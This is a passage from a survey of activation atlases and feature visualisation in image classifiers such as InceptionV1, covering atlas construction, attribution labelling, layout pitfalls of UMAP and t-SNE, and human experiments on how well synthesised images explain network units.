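Suppose a layer has only two channels and the target is *v* = (1, 0), which involves only the first. One image produces *h* = (10, 10) and another produces *h* = (8, 0). Their dot products with the target are 10 and 8, so ordinary gradient ascent would favour the first image, even though it activates both channels equally. With *n* = 2, the first image's score falls to 10³ / 14.1² = 5, because its cosine is about 0.71, which squares to 0.5. The second image is exactly aligned with the target, so its score stays at 8. In a real layer, maximising a plain dot product might add eyes to an icon for fur if the eyes slightly increased the activation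 of the fur channels.

The score still depends on the length of *h*. Doubling *h* doubles the score for any *n*, so among images whose activations point in the target direction, the one with the strongest activation scores highest. An objective that used only the cosine, like the one in *Probing the Probes*, would give *h* = (0.1, 0) the same score as *h* = (8, 0).

### Whitening

Even with the right angle, the channels do not all count equally, because some have much larger activations than others and some tend to rise and fall together. Whitening corrects for both by rescaling the space so that the sampled vectors spread out equally in every direction. Feucht's *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* lists several other interpretability methods that use whitening.

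*Simple Activation Atlas* multiplies the activations of each pair of channels and averages the products over the sample, which gives a 512 × 512 matrix *C*. Whitening then replaces the target *v* with *C⁻¹v*, where *C⁻¹* is the inverse of *C*.

Two small examples show the effect:

- Suppose two channels are unrelated, and their squared activations average 100 and 1. A cell with the average (10, 2) has the new target (10/100, 2/1) = (0.1, 2). The first channel has the larger activation, but 10 is a typical value for it, whereas 2 is twice the typical value for the second.
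- Suppose instead that both squared activations average 1, and the product of the two channels averages 0.9. A cell with the average (1, 0.8) then has the new target (1.47, −0.53). The second channel is a little weaker than its relationship with the first would suggest, and the search now tries to make it weaker still.

An icon therefore exaggerates how the average of its cell differs from what is usual in the layer, rather than simply picturing that average. This might help explain why whitening makes icons clearer, since activity that almost every patch shares would otherwise appear in all of them. Carter and colleagues found that whitening can improve the images but did not fully understand why.

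The released code also differs slightly from the formula in the article. Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), who used it in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, multiply the dot product by the fourth power of the similarity and treat any similarity below 0.1 as 0.1. Their formula has an angle and a minimum where the atlas article has a cosine and a maximum, presumably by mistake. With the fourth power, *h* = (10, 10) scores only 2.5 in the earlier example. The lower limit probably helps at the start of the search, when the image is noise and *h* may be almost at right angles to the target. The fourth power and the gradient would then be close to zero, but the limit lets the search follow a scaled-down version of the ordinary dot product.

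### Labelling the cells

An icon shows what a cell's vectors have in common, but not how they affect the network's decision. For this, Carter and colleagues calculate an attribution for each sampled vector and each of the 1,000 classes:

attribution of h to class c = h · ∂logit_c / ∂h

The gradient measures how much a class's logit would change if each channel's activation increased slightly. Suppose *h* = (2, 3) and the gradient of the "fireboat" logit is (0.5, −0.2). Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives contributions of 1 and −0.6, so the attribution is 0.4. The atlas averages the attributions of all the vectors in a cell and labels the cell with the class that has the highest average.

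At mixed5b, the formula gives the vector's exact contribution to the logit, because after that layer the network only averages the 49 positions and multiplies the result by a fixed set of weights. At earlier layers it is an approximation. For example, a later neuron might compute *h₁ + h₂ − 3*, set negative results to zero, and pass the answer on as the logit. With *h* = (2, 2), the logit is 1 and both gradients are 1, so the attribution is 4, but setting both activations to zero would lower the logit by only 1.

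The gradient also depends on the rest of the photograph, so the same activation vector can have different attributions in different scenes. Averaging the attributions in a cell gives the typical effect of its activations across many scenes. In early layers this average is very small and the top classes are fairly arbitrary, because a texture on its own is weak evidence for any class.

Max-pooling also makes these gradients noisy. Carter and colleagues follow *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and divide the gradient among the activations in each neighbourhood in proportion to their size. For the values 5, 4, 1 and 0, the ordinary gradient goes entirely to the 5, while the modified gradient gives them 50%, 40%, 10% and 0%. This reduces noise, but it is no longer the network's true gradient.

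*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses the linear approximation because it is simple, predicts that better methods will replace it, and acknowledges evidence that many attribution methods are unreliable. It expresses more confidence in attribution between adjacent layers, where the relationship is almost linear. The labels at mixed5b are therefore more trustworthy than those at mixed4c, which has several modules between it and the logits.

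### Atlases for a single class

Attribution also lets a viewer look at one class at a time. The simplest way is to keep the whole atlas and set each icon's opacity according to its attribution to the class. Icons with low or negative attribution disappear, and the rest stay in place, so the viewer can see which regions of the layer contribute to the class.

Carter and colleagues built class activation atlases by selecting only the vectors that matter for the class and computing a new map from them. They generally got better results with t-SNE than with UMAP here, and they suspected this was because the selected data are much sparser.

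Carter and colleagues select vectors for a class in one of two ways. Filtering by rank keeps a vector if it supports that class more than any other. Filtering by magnitude keeps a vector if its attribution to the class is large, even if it supports another class more. Suppose a vector from a blue background has an attribution of 0.2 to "snorkel" and less to every other class, while a vector from a fish has 1.5 to "snorkel" and 3 to a class of fish. Filtering by rank keeps only the background vector, while filtering by magnitude with a threshold of 1 keeps only the fish vector. Filtering by rank can therefore include weak evidence and miss strong evidence that several classes share. They mention that the two methods can be combined.

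An atlas that compares two classes has a different layout. An icon's horizontal position shows the difference between its attributions to the two classes, so an icon far to one side supports one class much more than the other. Left and right have no such meaning in an ordinary atlas. Only the vertical position comes from t-SNE, which places similar vectors at similar heights.

### Clusters, computing time and a check on an untrained network

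Dividing the map into squares can split a natural group of vectors. Carter and colleagues also tried grouping the original vectors directly, using k-means, a version of k-means that groups vectors by angle, and DBSCAN, which looks for densely populated regions. K-means is designed to find centres close to groups of real activation vectors, whereas a cell's average may not be close to any such group. Even so, Carter and colleagues judged subjectively that icons made from cluster centres looked worse and were harder to interpret. They left the best trade-off between the methods as an open question.

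Carter and colleagues can also divide the grid more finely without moving anything on the map, so each region keeps its place as the viewer zooms in. Clustering again with more clusters would not necessarily split the old clusters neatly into smaller ones.

Making an atlas took between several minutes and several hours, partly because every occupied cell needs its own search for an image. A 40 by 40 grid can require 1,600 searches, and an 80 by 80 grid can require 6,400. UMAP and t-SNE are both reasonable choices for the map, but switching between them or changing the settings of either can produce a different atlas from the same vectors.

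UMAP can find apparent structure in noise, so Gilboa and Gur-Ari tested whether the procedure would produce a convincing atlas from a small, untrained convolutional network with random weights. They used a 15 by 15 grid and the layer just before the class scores. The map showed no clusters and the icons were not interpretable, although images of similar colours tended to lie close together.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari also made an atlas from the pixels of handwritten digits instead of a network's activations. The digits still formed groups, but the groups were less distinct and the icons less clear than in a trained network's atlas. So some of the order in an atlas can come from simple similarities between the input images. The sharper groups and recognisable icons seem to require training, though they judged this by eye and on networks much smaller than InceptionV1.

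## What atlases revealed about image classifiers, and what they hid

In a trained InceptionV1, many icons fall into regions that a person can name. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* starts its tour at mixed4c, a layer in the middle of the network. One corner of this atlas contains eyes, noses and fur that look like those of mammals in general rather than particular species. Animals' backs appear below them, followed by legs and feet on different kinds of ground, then ground with no animal on it, and then beaches and open water. Other regions contain text, people, and round fruit grouped mostly by colour.

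The class labels add information that the icons lack. Icons of water support "starfish" and "sea lion" although they show no animals, so the network apparently treats the sea as evidence for animals that live there. The same icons also support "lakeside" and "hippopotamus", which suggests that this layer hardly separates lakes from oceans. ImageNet has very few classes for people, but many of its photographs include them. Icons of people support classes for things they use or wear, such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". These icons also have a uniform skin colour, which Carter and colleagues suspect reflects the training photographs.

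### From textures to objects

At mixed3b, the icons show textures and simple patterns. At mixed4c, they show things that many classes share, such as eyes, leaves and water. At mixed5b, they correspond more closely to the output classes. This change is partly due to the architecture. An activation vector at mixed3b depends on a region at most 91 pixels wide, so it can't represent an object that fills a 224-pixel photograph.

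Later layers also combine concepts that earlier layers represent separately. At mixed4c, sand and water have separate icons, and both strongly support "sandbar". At mixed5b, a single icon contains both sand and water.

At mixed4d, the icons that support "fireboat" form groups for windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, but the backgrounds help separate the two classes, because fireboats have water behind them and streetcars have buildings. Carter and colleagues summarise the fireboat as windows plus crane plus water, but the atlas doesn't test whether the network needs all three together. Attribution estimates each activation vector's contribution separately, so it can't show whether a crane and some water would be enough. Carter and colleagues also acknowledge that they cherry-picked the icons for this comparison.

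### Testing the atlas with pasted patches

The best evidence that an atlas can reveal something useful is an experiment on whole photographs. Carter and colleagues made an atlas comparing "snorkel" with "scuba diver" and found a round, shiny, metallic icon on the scuba diver side. Its strongest attribution was to "steam locomotive". They concluded that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise divers' air tanks, and called such detectors "multi-use" features. To test this, they pasted something that resembled the icon into a photograph of a snorkeller and checked the class scores.

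They also compared "grey whale" with "great white shark". One icon on the shark side had its strongest attribution to "baseball", apparently because red stitching on white leather resembles white teeth in a pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top class changed to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball". The results for the snorkel photograph followed much the same pattern.

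A third comparison, of "frying pan" with "wok", showed an icon resembling noodles on the wok's side. Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the score for the original class less than the other patches had. This fits the atlas, where the noodle icon was closer to the centre and so counted less strongly towards "wok". Carter and colleagues suspected that the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans.

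They then tested sets of ten patches, including these examples, on 1,000 training photographs of the class they wanted to change. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about two out of five photographs, or about one in two when they could choose the best of the four corners and the best size for each photograph. Some of that increase is automatic, because each photograph gets several attempts instead of one.

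A patch might also work just by covering up evidence for the original class, so they compared each one with a patch of random noise. This control is useful but lenient, because noise contains no object and so can't show how often an unrelated object, such as a teapot, would also make the classifier label a whale as a shark.

Carter and colleagues caution that many comparisons don't reveal patches of this kind, that some icons produce weak or useless patches, and that they tried only one network. Adversarial patches, which an optimiser designs to fool a classifier, work far more reliably. The baseball is interesting because people thought of it after looking at the atlas, before they knew that such patches existed.

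The experiment therefore supports a prediction about the network's output, but it is weaker evidence for the explanation about multi-use features, because a pasted baseball changes many activation vectors at once. A more direct test would change only the suspected direction inside the network and leave the photograph unchanged.

### When an average matches none of its inputs

Each icon represents an average of activation vectors, which can differ from every vector that went into it. Suppose a layer has one channel for fur and one for water, and a cell contains two activation vectors, (4, 0) from a photograph of a dog and (0, 4) from one of a lake. Their average is (2, 2), a direction that neither photograph produced. The icon would then be optimised to excite both channels equally, and might show wet fur.

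If a cell contains two vectors of equal length at right angles, the cosine between their average and each of them is 0.71. This is the worst case for two such vectors in a layer whose activations are never negative, because they can't be more than 90 degrees apart. With *n* vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another, the cosine falls to 1/√*n*, or 0.1 for 100 vectors. The vectors in a real cell should be much more alike, since UMAP is designed to place similar vectors together. But the size of an icon only indicates how many vectors the cell contains, so a viewer can't tell how similar they are.

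Averaging causes the same problem for labels. Suppose a cell contains two vectors. One has an attribution of 3 to "wolf" and 2 to "otter", the other has 3 to "seal" and 2 to "otter", and all their other attributions are zero. The averages are 1.5 for "wolf", 1.5 for "seal" and 2 for "otter", so the cell's label is "otter", although neither vector supports that class most.

Smaller cells would make mixed icons and labels rarer, but only if the map places similar vectors next to each other.

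### Grouping vectors before drawing the map

Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019), in *TopoAct*, object that averaging vectors by their position on a flat map can introduce errors, because the map distorts neighbourhoods. They group the vectors in the original space instead, using a method called mapper:

1. Take 300,000 activation vectors from one layer, one per photograph.
2. Divide the range of the vectors' lengths into 70 overlapping intervals.
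3. Within each interval, use DBSCAN to find groups of vectors that lie close together.
4. Draw each group as a point, and link two points if their groups share a vector, which the overlaps make possible.

The resulting graph can have branches and loops. At mixed4c, Rathore and colleagues found a group of 381 vectors whose most common classes were "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig". Two branches led away from this seemingly random mix, one towards animals' legs and the other towards human faces. Photographs of rugby players can contain both legs and faces.

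They then marked the vectors from these branches on a UMAP map and a t-SNE map of the same layer. The vectors were scattered across both maps, and no branch was visible. To check that the branches were not an artefact of mapper, they took about 86,000 neighbouring vectors and applied PCA. The branch vectors formed clusters separable from their neighbours.

This shows that an atlas can miss structure in the data. It doesn't show how often, because Rathore and colleagues chose the example for its interest and checked it on the same photographs in which they had found it. Mapper also requires choices, including whether to divide vectors by length, how much overlap to use, and how close two vectors must be for DBSCAN to count them as neighbours. Rathore and colleagues still average the vectors in each group to make its icon, and they admit that the resulting images can be hard to interpret. One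 group that mixed foxes, Siamese cats and hogs produced a blur of colours and textures.

### Reading too much into the layout

The large-scale arrangement of a UMAP or t-SNE map, such as animals in one corner and text in another, largely reflects the points' starting positions, though viewers naturally read meaning into it. According to *SQuadMDS* (2022), two runs from different random starts will very probably produce different arrangements. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) advises researchers to warn readers that the placement of clusters and the distances between them may mean nothing, and to publish their settings and some alternative maps. The warning seems necessary because *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly interpret such distances.

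The clusters can also mislead. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) analyses discontinuities in t-SNE and UMAP maps, which can split data that belong together and create false clusters. Conversely, *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) describes earlier work in which t-SNE failed to show clear clusters in real datasets, even after reasonable tuning.

In the atlas article, Carter and colleagues compared the maps of successive layers and saw a vague mammal-like area at mixed4a turn into separate "peninsulas" by mixed4e. They took this as a sign that the network was refining its concepts. The icons do become more specific, but the shape of a peninsula depends partly on UMAP.

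*Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) lists 45 articles that use such maps to check whether a network has learned the right features, and describes an informal test of that practice. Colleagues looked at maps from four stages or versions of a network for handwritten digits, three with over 90% accuracy and one with about 70%, and tried to pick the least accurate. They succeeded about half the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the maps helped but were not reliable.

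Activation atlases are partly protected from these errors because each icon is made from the original vectors, not their positions on the map. Neighbouring icons that look alike probably come from similar averages. Distance is harder to check, and two similar icons on opposite sides of an atlas could represent almost the same direction.

### Paths across the map

Carter and colleagues also traced paths along which the icons seem to change in one respect. The number of fruits changes along one path, the number of people along another, and the blurriness of plants along a third. They drew these paths on the finished map and say they don't know what the paths correspond to in the original space. A straight line on the map could correspond to a winding route through the original 512 dimensions, or to a jump from one part of that space to another.

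In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) looked for such gradual changes without a flat map. They collected a million activation vectors, found directions along which these vary, and synthesised images for points along each direction. They compared PCA, which requires the directions to be at right angles, with independent component analysis (ICA), which doesn't.

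They first tried the methods on artificial filters for striped patterns, where they knew the stripes should vary in frequency, angle and phase. ICA found all three, while PCA missed the angle. In each of InceptionV1's first two layers, ICA also found all seven properties they expected from earlier studies of individual neurons, including several colour contrasts.

These layers are much simpler than mixed4c, so the result doesn't confirm the paths for fruit or crowds. Dey and colleagues had no numerical measure of success and judged the images by eye. They warn that people notice a change more readily when they expect it, and the same risk applies to the paths on an atlas.

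### Combinations, layers and networks

Even with a perfect layout, an atlas would not show how activation vectors are composed. A few hundred neurons can combine in an enormous number of ways, and the atlas shows a sample of these combinations without the parts that make them up. It therefore gives little help in predicting an unfamiliar combination, and it cannot show many of the links between its own regions. Carter and colleagues thought that factorising the activations into shared parts might recover some of this information, but they didn't know how to do it.

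Atlases are also hard to compare. Similar features appear in unrelated places on the maps of two layers or two networks, so a viewer has to match them by eye. This is partly why Carter and colleagues considered atlases inadequate for improving models.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari compared networks despite this by looking at which groups each atlas contains and ignoring where the groups lie. They trained two networks on handwritten digits, one with 20 neurons in the layer before the class scores and one with 2,048. Both reached 99.0% accuracy, but only the wide network's atlas had separate groups for 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossbar. On small colour photographs, a wide network's atlas separated cars by colour and horses by the direction they faced, although the network was slightly less accurate than the narrow one (82% compared with 83%). But images made for single neurons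 were less recognisable in the wide networks, so the information seems to be spread over many neurons.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari then tested, without using atlases, whether wide networks keep details that their original task doesn't require. If so, those details should help with a new task. The researchers trained networks to recognise how far a digit had been shifted sideways, froze all the layers except the last, and retrained that layer to recognise the digit itself. Width hardly affected accuracy on the shifts, but wider networks were much more accurate on the digits.

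Some of this gain may arise because narrow layers lose information. The digit images have 784 pixels, more than the number of neurons in the narrower layers. Accuracy rose quickly up to a width of 784, where it only matched that of a linear classifier trained on the raw pixels, and more slowly beyond that. The narrower networks also had more layers, to keep the number of weights about the same. Still, wider networks also did better in a second test, in which they learned broad categories of photographs, such as aquatic mammals, and then had to make finer distinctions, such as between beavers and dolphins. The atlases suggested a hypothesis that held up in a separate test, but the test doesn't confirm any particular group on the map.

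### Later kinds of atlas

Researchers still use the original format. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) applies it to UNI, a vision transformer for images of tissue samples. The paper mostly maps layer 14 of 24, because earlier layers mainly represented simple features and later ones gave increasingly fragmented results. The choice of layer therefore affects how orderly a network appears.

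In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) introduced the feature attribution atlas, which maps why images excite or inhibit a single feature. For each image, they list how much each activation in an earlier layer contributes to the feature, positively or negatively. From 100,000 images, they keep the 10,000 with the largest contributions overall, arrange their lists with UMAP, average the lists in each cell, and synthesise an icon from each average. They then pass each icon back through the network and colour its border by how strongly it activates the feature, a check the original atlas lacked.

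An image synthesised to lower the activation of neuron 9 in layer mixed3b suggests that smooth, low-frequency patterns inhibit it, but ReLU discards negative values, so a strongly negative response would serve no purpose. In the atlas, the inhibition matters when an image also contains something that excites the neuron, because it keeps the response moderate.

Superposition makes such maps less reliable in deeper layers. If features overlap, an image can produce large positive and negative contributions that cancel out, even though it contains nothing relevant to the feature. Hamblin and colleagues found signs of this in deeper layers, where the same images tended to have large contributions for many different features.

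*From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (Shu, 2026), a preprint, pairs images with interventions inside the network. Its "prediction-conditioned" atlases show groups of channels for individual photographs. Shu used three bird-species classifiers and 16 correctly classified photographs for each. For every photograph, Shu ranked the channels by their estimated contribution to the predicted class's lead over its rivals, and took the top 1, 4, 8 and 16 at each of four depths. The method then produces an image for each group by tracing its activations back through the network, without a gradient-ascent search.

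Separately, Shu replaced the activations of these channels with their average values and measured how far the lead fell. It fell further than it did for comparable random channels in all 48 combinations of network, depth and group size. The baseball experiment lacked this kind of internal test. However, Shu had selected the channels using an estimate of the same effect that the intervention measures, so a larger fall is expected if the estimate is any good. The intervention does not use the images, as Shu acknowledges, so the 48 results would be the same even if every image were misleading.

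## How well synthesised images explain a network to people

A synthesised image is useful only if people can learn from it how the network behaves. For more than ten years after Erhan and colleagues introduced gradient-ascent synthesis, researchers judged this mostly by looking at the images. The first controlled experiments on units inside a network compared synthesised images with a much simpler alternative, the real photographs that activate a unit most strongly, known as dataset examples.

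### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people two photographs, one among those that activate a channel of InceptionV1 most and one among those that activate it least. Participants had to pick the one that activates the channel more. They also saw nine reference images that strongly activate the channel and nine that activate it as little as possible. In some trials the reference images were synthetic, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, and in others they were ImageNet photographs.

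The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs, and close to chance (50%) with no reference images. On correct answers, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images.

In a second experiment with 23 people, the same arrangement gave 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. With only one strongly activating reference image, the figures were 64% and 73%. Photographs also did better in the two other arrangements Borowski and colleagues tried.

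People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Channels that *Feature Visualization* had presented as especially interpretable were slightly easier than random ones, but the difference was not significant. With so few participants, the experiments could have missed moderate differences.

The task gives photographs an advantage, because participants also choose between photographs. Borowski and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that explanations of networks are mainly meant for natural inputs. They also designed the task to be as easy as possible, so the accuracies are closer to an upper limit than to a typical value.

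### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

*Feature Visualization* claims that synthesised images can separate what causes a unit's response from what only accompanies it. If so, they should help people predict how covering part of a photograph changes the response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this on InceptionV1 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

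The experiment involved 323 crowdworkers, and the main analysis covers 50 in each of five groups:

- One group saw nine synthetic images.
- One saw nine photographs.
- One saw five photographs and four synthetic images.
- One saw photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch.
- One saw no reference images.

The group without reference images was right 60% of the time, compared with 67% for the group with synthetic images and 66% to 67% for the other three groups. Only the group without images differed significantly from the rest. The two lead researchers also did the task and were only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowdworkers.

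Simple rules came close to these scores. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible gave 63%, and so did choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied region. The reference images therefore added only about four points to what people could score without knowing anything about the unit.

This is evidence against the claim that synthesised images give people special insight into causes. But photographs no longer did better than synthesised images either, so their advantage in the earlier experiments depends on the task. The square also has a fixed size, so it may cover more or less than the feature. Zimmermann and colleagues found that accuracy varied greatly between units and tended to be higher when the effects of the two squares differed more.

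The later tests of MACO and VITAL used similar tasks, but their scores are not comparable with these because MACO's task, at least, was much easier even without synthetic images.

### Larger and newer networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether larger networks are easier to interpret. They might be, because with more units, fewer features have to share each one. The study used the task of choosing between two photographs to compare nine networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 responses passed the quality checks.

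Scale made little difference to people's accuracy. With photographs as references, they were about 80% accurate for every network, and slightly less accurate for the newest designs than for InceptionV1. With synthetic images, accuracy was lower for every network tested this way, and it tended to be lowest for the best classifiers.

The comparison is not entirely fair to newer networks, because researchers had refined the synthesis recipe mainly on InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but not every other setting. They made no synthetic images for the vision transformers, because no generally accepted recipe existed for them.

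A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples had significantly more useful synthesised images than an ordinary ResNet-50, though photographs were still much more useful. The improvement fits the idea that much of the noise in synthesised images comes from the same weakness that makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples.

For two of the networks, the researchers then made the task harder. They kept the same reference images but asked people to compare photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of images do, so people had learned to recognise the unit's most extreme inputs but not much about how it responds to the rest.

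### A flaw in the two-choice task

Participants can sometimes find the right answer by elimination. If the weakly activating references all show corn and one of the two photographs shows corn, the other is probably correct, whatever the unit detects. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured this effect by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. Guessing would give a score of 50%, and 62 participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50, while 46 participants scored 53.6% on a vision transformer.

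This changes the comparison between networks. In the 2023 data, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but measured from these new baselines, the transformer is ahead by three or four points. The flaw matters less for the comparison between photographs and synthetic images, because in the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, photographs also did better when people saw no weakly activating references.

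Colin and colleagues designed two tasks in which people can't reach the answer by eliminating a wrong option. In the first, people click where they think a feature is active in a new photograph. Each click is scored against a heat map of the feature's actual location, and a click at a point of average heat scores 50. In the second, people describe the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, and the analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people on six vision transformers.

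Two of the transformers had trained on labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets for use in many tasks. The larger of the first two scored 86 on the clicking task, while the foundation models, which are similar in size, scored 71 to 80. Participants also agreed less when describing the foundation models' features. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the foundation model with the lowest clicking score, so their confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the features.

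Networks whose features are active in small, well-defined regions tended to score higher on both tasks. This finding rests on only six networks, and the same kind of heat map was used to measure both how concentrated a feature is and how accurately people click. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activation is and how well people understood it, although they compared single units rather than whole networks.

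These results are further evidence that newer vision models are not automatically easier to interpret. They don't show whether synthetic images are now more useful than photographs, because every participant saw a MACO image, nine photographs and their heat maps together.

### Scores that replace human participants

Human experiments are expensive. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) therefore replaced participants with LPIPS, a measure of how similar two images look. The LPIPS results agreed with the human data for the early layers of a ResNet-50, but less so for later ones.

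In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) developed an interpretability score that correlates well with human results. The Brendel Group's companion page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports that the score also reproduces the 2023 ranking of networks. That ranking comes from the two-choice task, so the task's uneven baselines may also affect the score.

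*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced the Monosemanticity Score, which measures how similar a feature's most strongly activating photographs are to one another. In a study with 1,000 questions, people compared the photographs for pairs of features. Their choices matched the score 55.7% of the time when the two features had nearly equal scores, and 93.5% when the scores were far apart. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses the score as its main measure of interpretability.

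*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also checked its automated measures against human judgements. It found that interpretability differs strongly between networks, whereas the human scores from 2023 differed little. The results may not conflict, because the measures are different.

Human studies have also become cheaper. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) compared five methods of explaining neurons and reduced the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720 by choosing more carefully which images to show people and combining their ratings more efficiently.

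Automated scores help find units that people are likely to understand, but they are not enough to judge whether synthesised images are good explanations. For example, a high Monosemanticity Score means the photographs that most strongly activate a feature look alike, but a synthesised image of the same feature could still be misleading.

### Whether synthesised images activate the same units as photographs

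In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested synthesised images without asking people to interpret them. If a synthesised image of a cat shows how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats, in every layer where those units matter. They made images for the class units at the top of InceptionV1, because we know what each of those units should detect. They passed the images through the network and compared the activations in each layer with those from photographs.

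The comparison uses a rank correlation, which is high when the units that respond most strongly to one image also respond most strongly to the other, and likewise for the weakest responses. Geirhos and colleagues rescaled it so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes. Suppose two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.5 in some layer, and a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph have a correlation of 0.3. A synthetic cat image with a correlation of 0.35 to cat photographs would then score 0.25, because 0.35 is a quarter of the way from 0.3 to 0.5.

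In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, synthetic images scored close to 0. They were about as similar to photographs of their own class as photographs of unrelated classes were. The scores rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same results.

A low score in the earliest layers is not very worrying, because a good picture of a cat could have unusual colours or textures. Two photographs of cats may also be barely more similar in those layers than photographs of a cat and an aeroplane, in which case the rescaling magnifies small differences. The low scores in the middle layers matter more, because units there respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images don't explain how the network processes photographs.

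That is a strong conclusion to draw from a test of one network, one synthesis method and only the units of the last layer. An image made for a unit in the middle of the network might do better, because fewer layers separate the image from the unit. But it would be harder to test, because nobody knows in advance which photographs should count as the unit's class. Geirhos and colleagues point out that passing the test wouldn't prove that an image is reliable, and they recommend the test as a minimum requirement for new methods.

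They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations are misleading but its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a perfect visualisation could guarantee. Suppose a person knows exactly which images give a unit's highest and lowest activations, along with both values. How well can this person predict the unit's activation *f(x)* for any other image *x*?

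Guessing halfway between a function's highest and lowest values is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for most kinds of function, no method of predicting other values from the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error. For any function of such a kind, there is another of the same kind with the same highest and lowest points but very different values elsewhere, and the visualisation can't be used to distinguish them.

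An image with a single pixel, whose value can range from 0 to 1, shows the problem. Suppose that *f* is 0 when the pixel is 0, and 1 when the pixel is 1. If we know only that *f* never decreases, its value at 0.5 could be anything from 0 to 1, whereas if we know that *f* is a straight line, that value must be 0.5.

Two functions of two pixels can have the same minimising and maximising images even if they depend mainly on different pixels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the functions 0.9*x₁* + 0.1*x₂* and 0.1*x₁* + 0.9*x₂* both have their lowest value, 0, at (0, 0) and their highest value, 1, at (1, 1). But for the image (1, 0), the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

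| What we know about the function | Can we predict its value? | Can we tell whether it is nearer the highest or the lowest value? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| It consists of flat or sloping linear pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex (curves upwards) | No | No |
| It cannot be steeper than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
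| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" here means that there is no guarantee; people in the experiments still predicted activations better than chance. The same difficulty affects dataset examples, because if *f* could be any function, its values for nine photographs don't determine its value for a tenth. Both methods rely on real networks being more regular than the worst case, and only experiments can show how regular they are.

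### Arguments for keeping synthesised images

The occlusion experiment doesn't settle whether synthetic images help people distinguish what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. It used photographs that strongly activate the unit, in which the two tend to appear together. If a unit detects dogs' eyes, a square over the face hides the eyes as well, so someone who wrongly thinks the unit detects faces will still answer correctly. A sharper test would use images that separate the two, such as a dog's face with its eyes covered. Synthetic images might have a clearer advantage in that test.

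Dataset examples also can't show a pattern that activates a unit strongly but never occurs in the available photographs. The human experiments used ImageNet for both the reference photographs and the photographs that people had to judge, so they were unlikely to reveal this weakness.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* adds a statistical objection to choosing every photograph above some threshold. Suppose that 900 photographs activate a unit between 5 and 6, 90 between 6 and 7, and 10 above 7. With a threshold of 5, 90% of the selected photographs are in the lowest band, and raising the threshold to 6 removes all of them. A small change in the threshold could therefore change what the unit appears to respond to. The paper proposes giving photographs more weight the more they activate the unit, without a sharp cut-off. In a simulation with simple two-dimensional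 data, the selection changed 25% to 54% less when the target activation moved slightly. The objection matters less for the nine top photographs that people typically saw in the experiments, but those show only what activates the unit most strongly.

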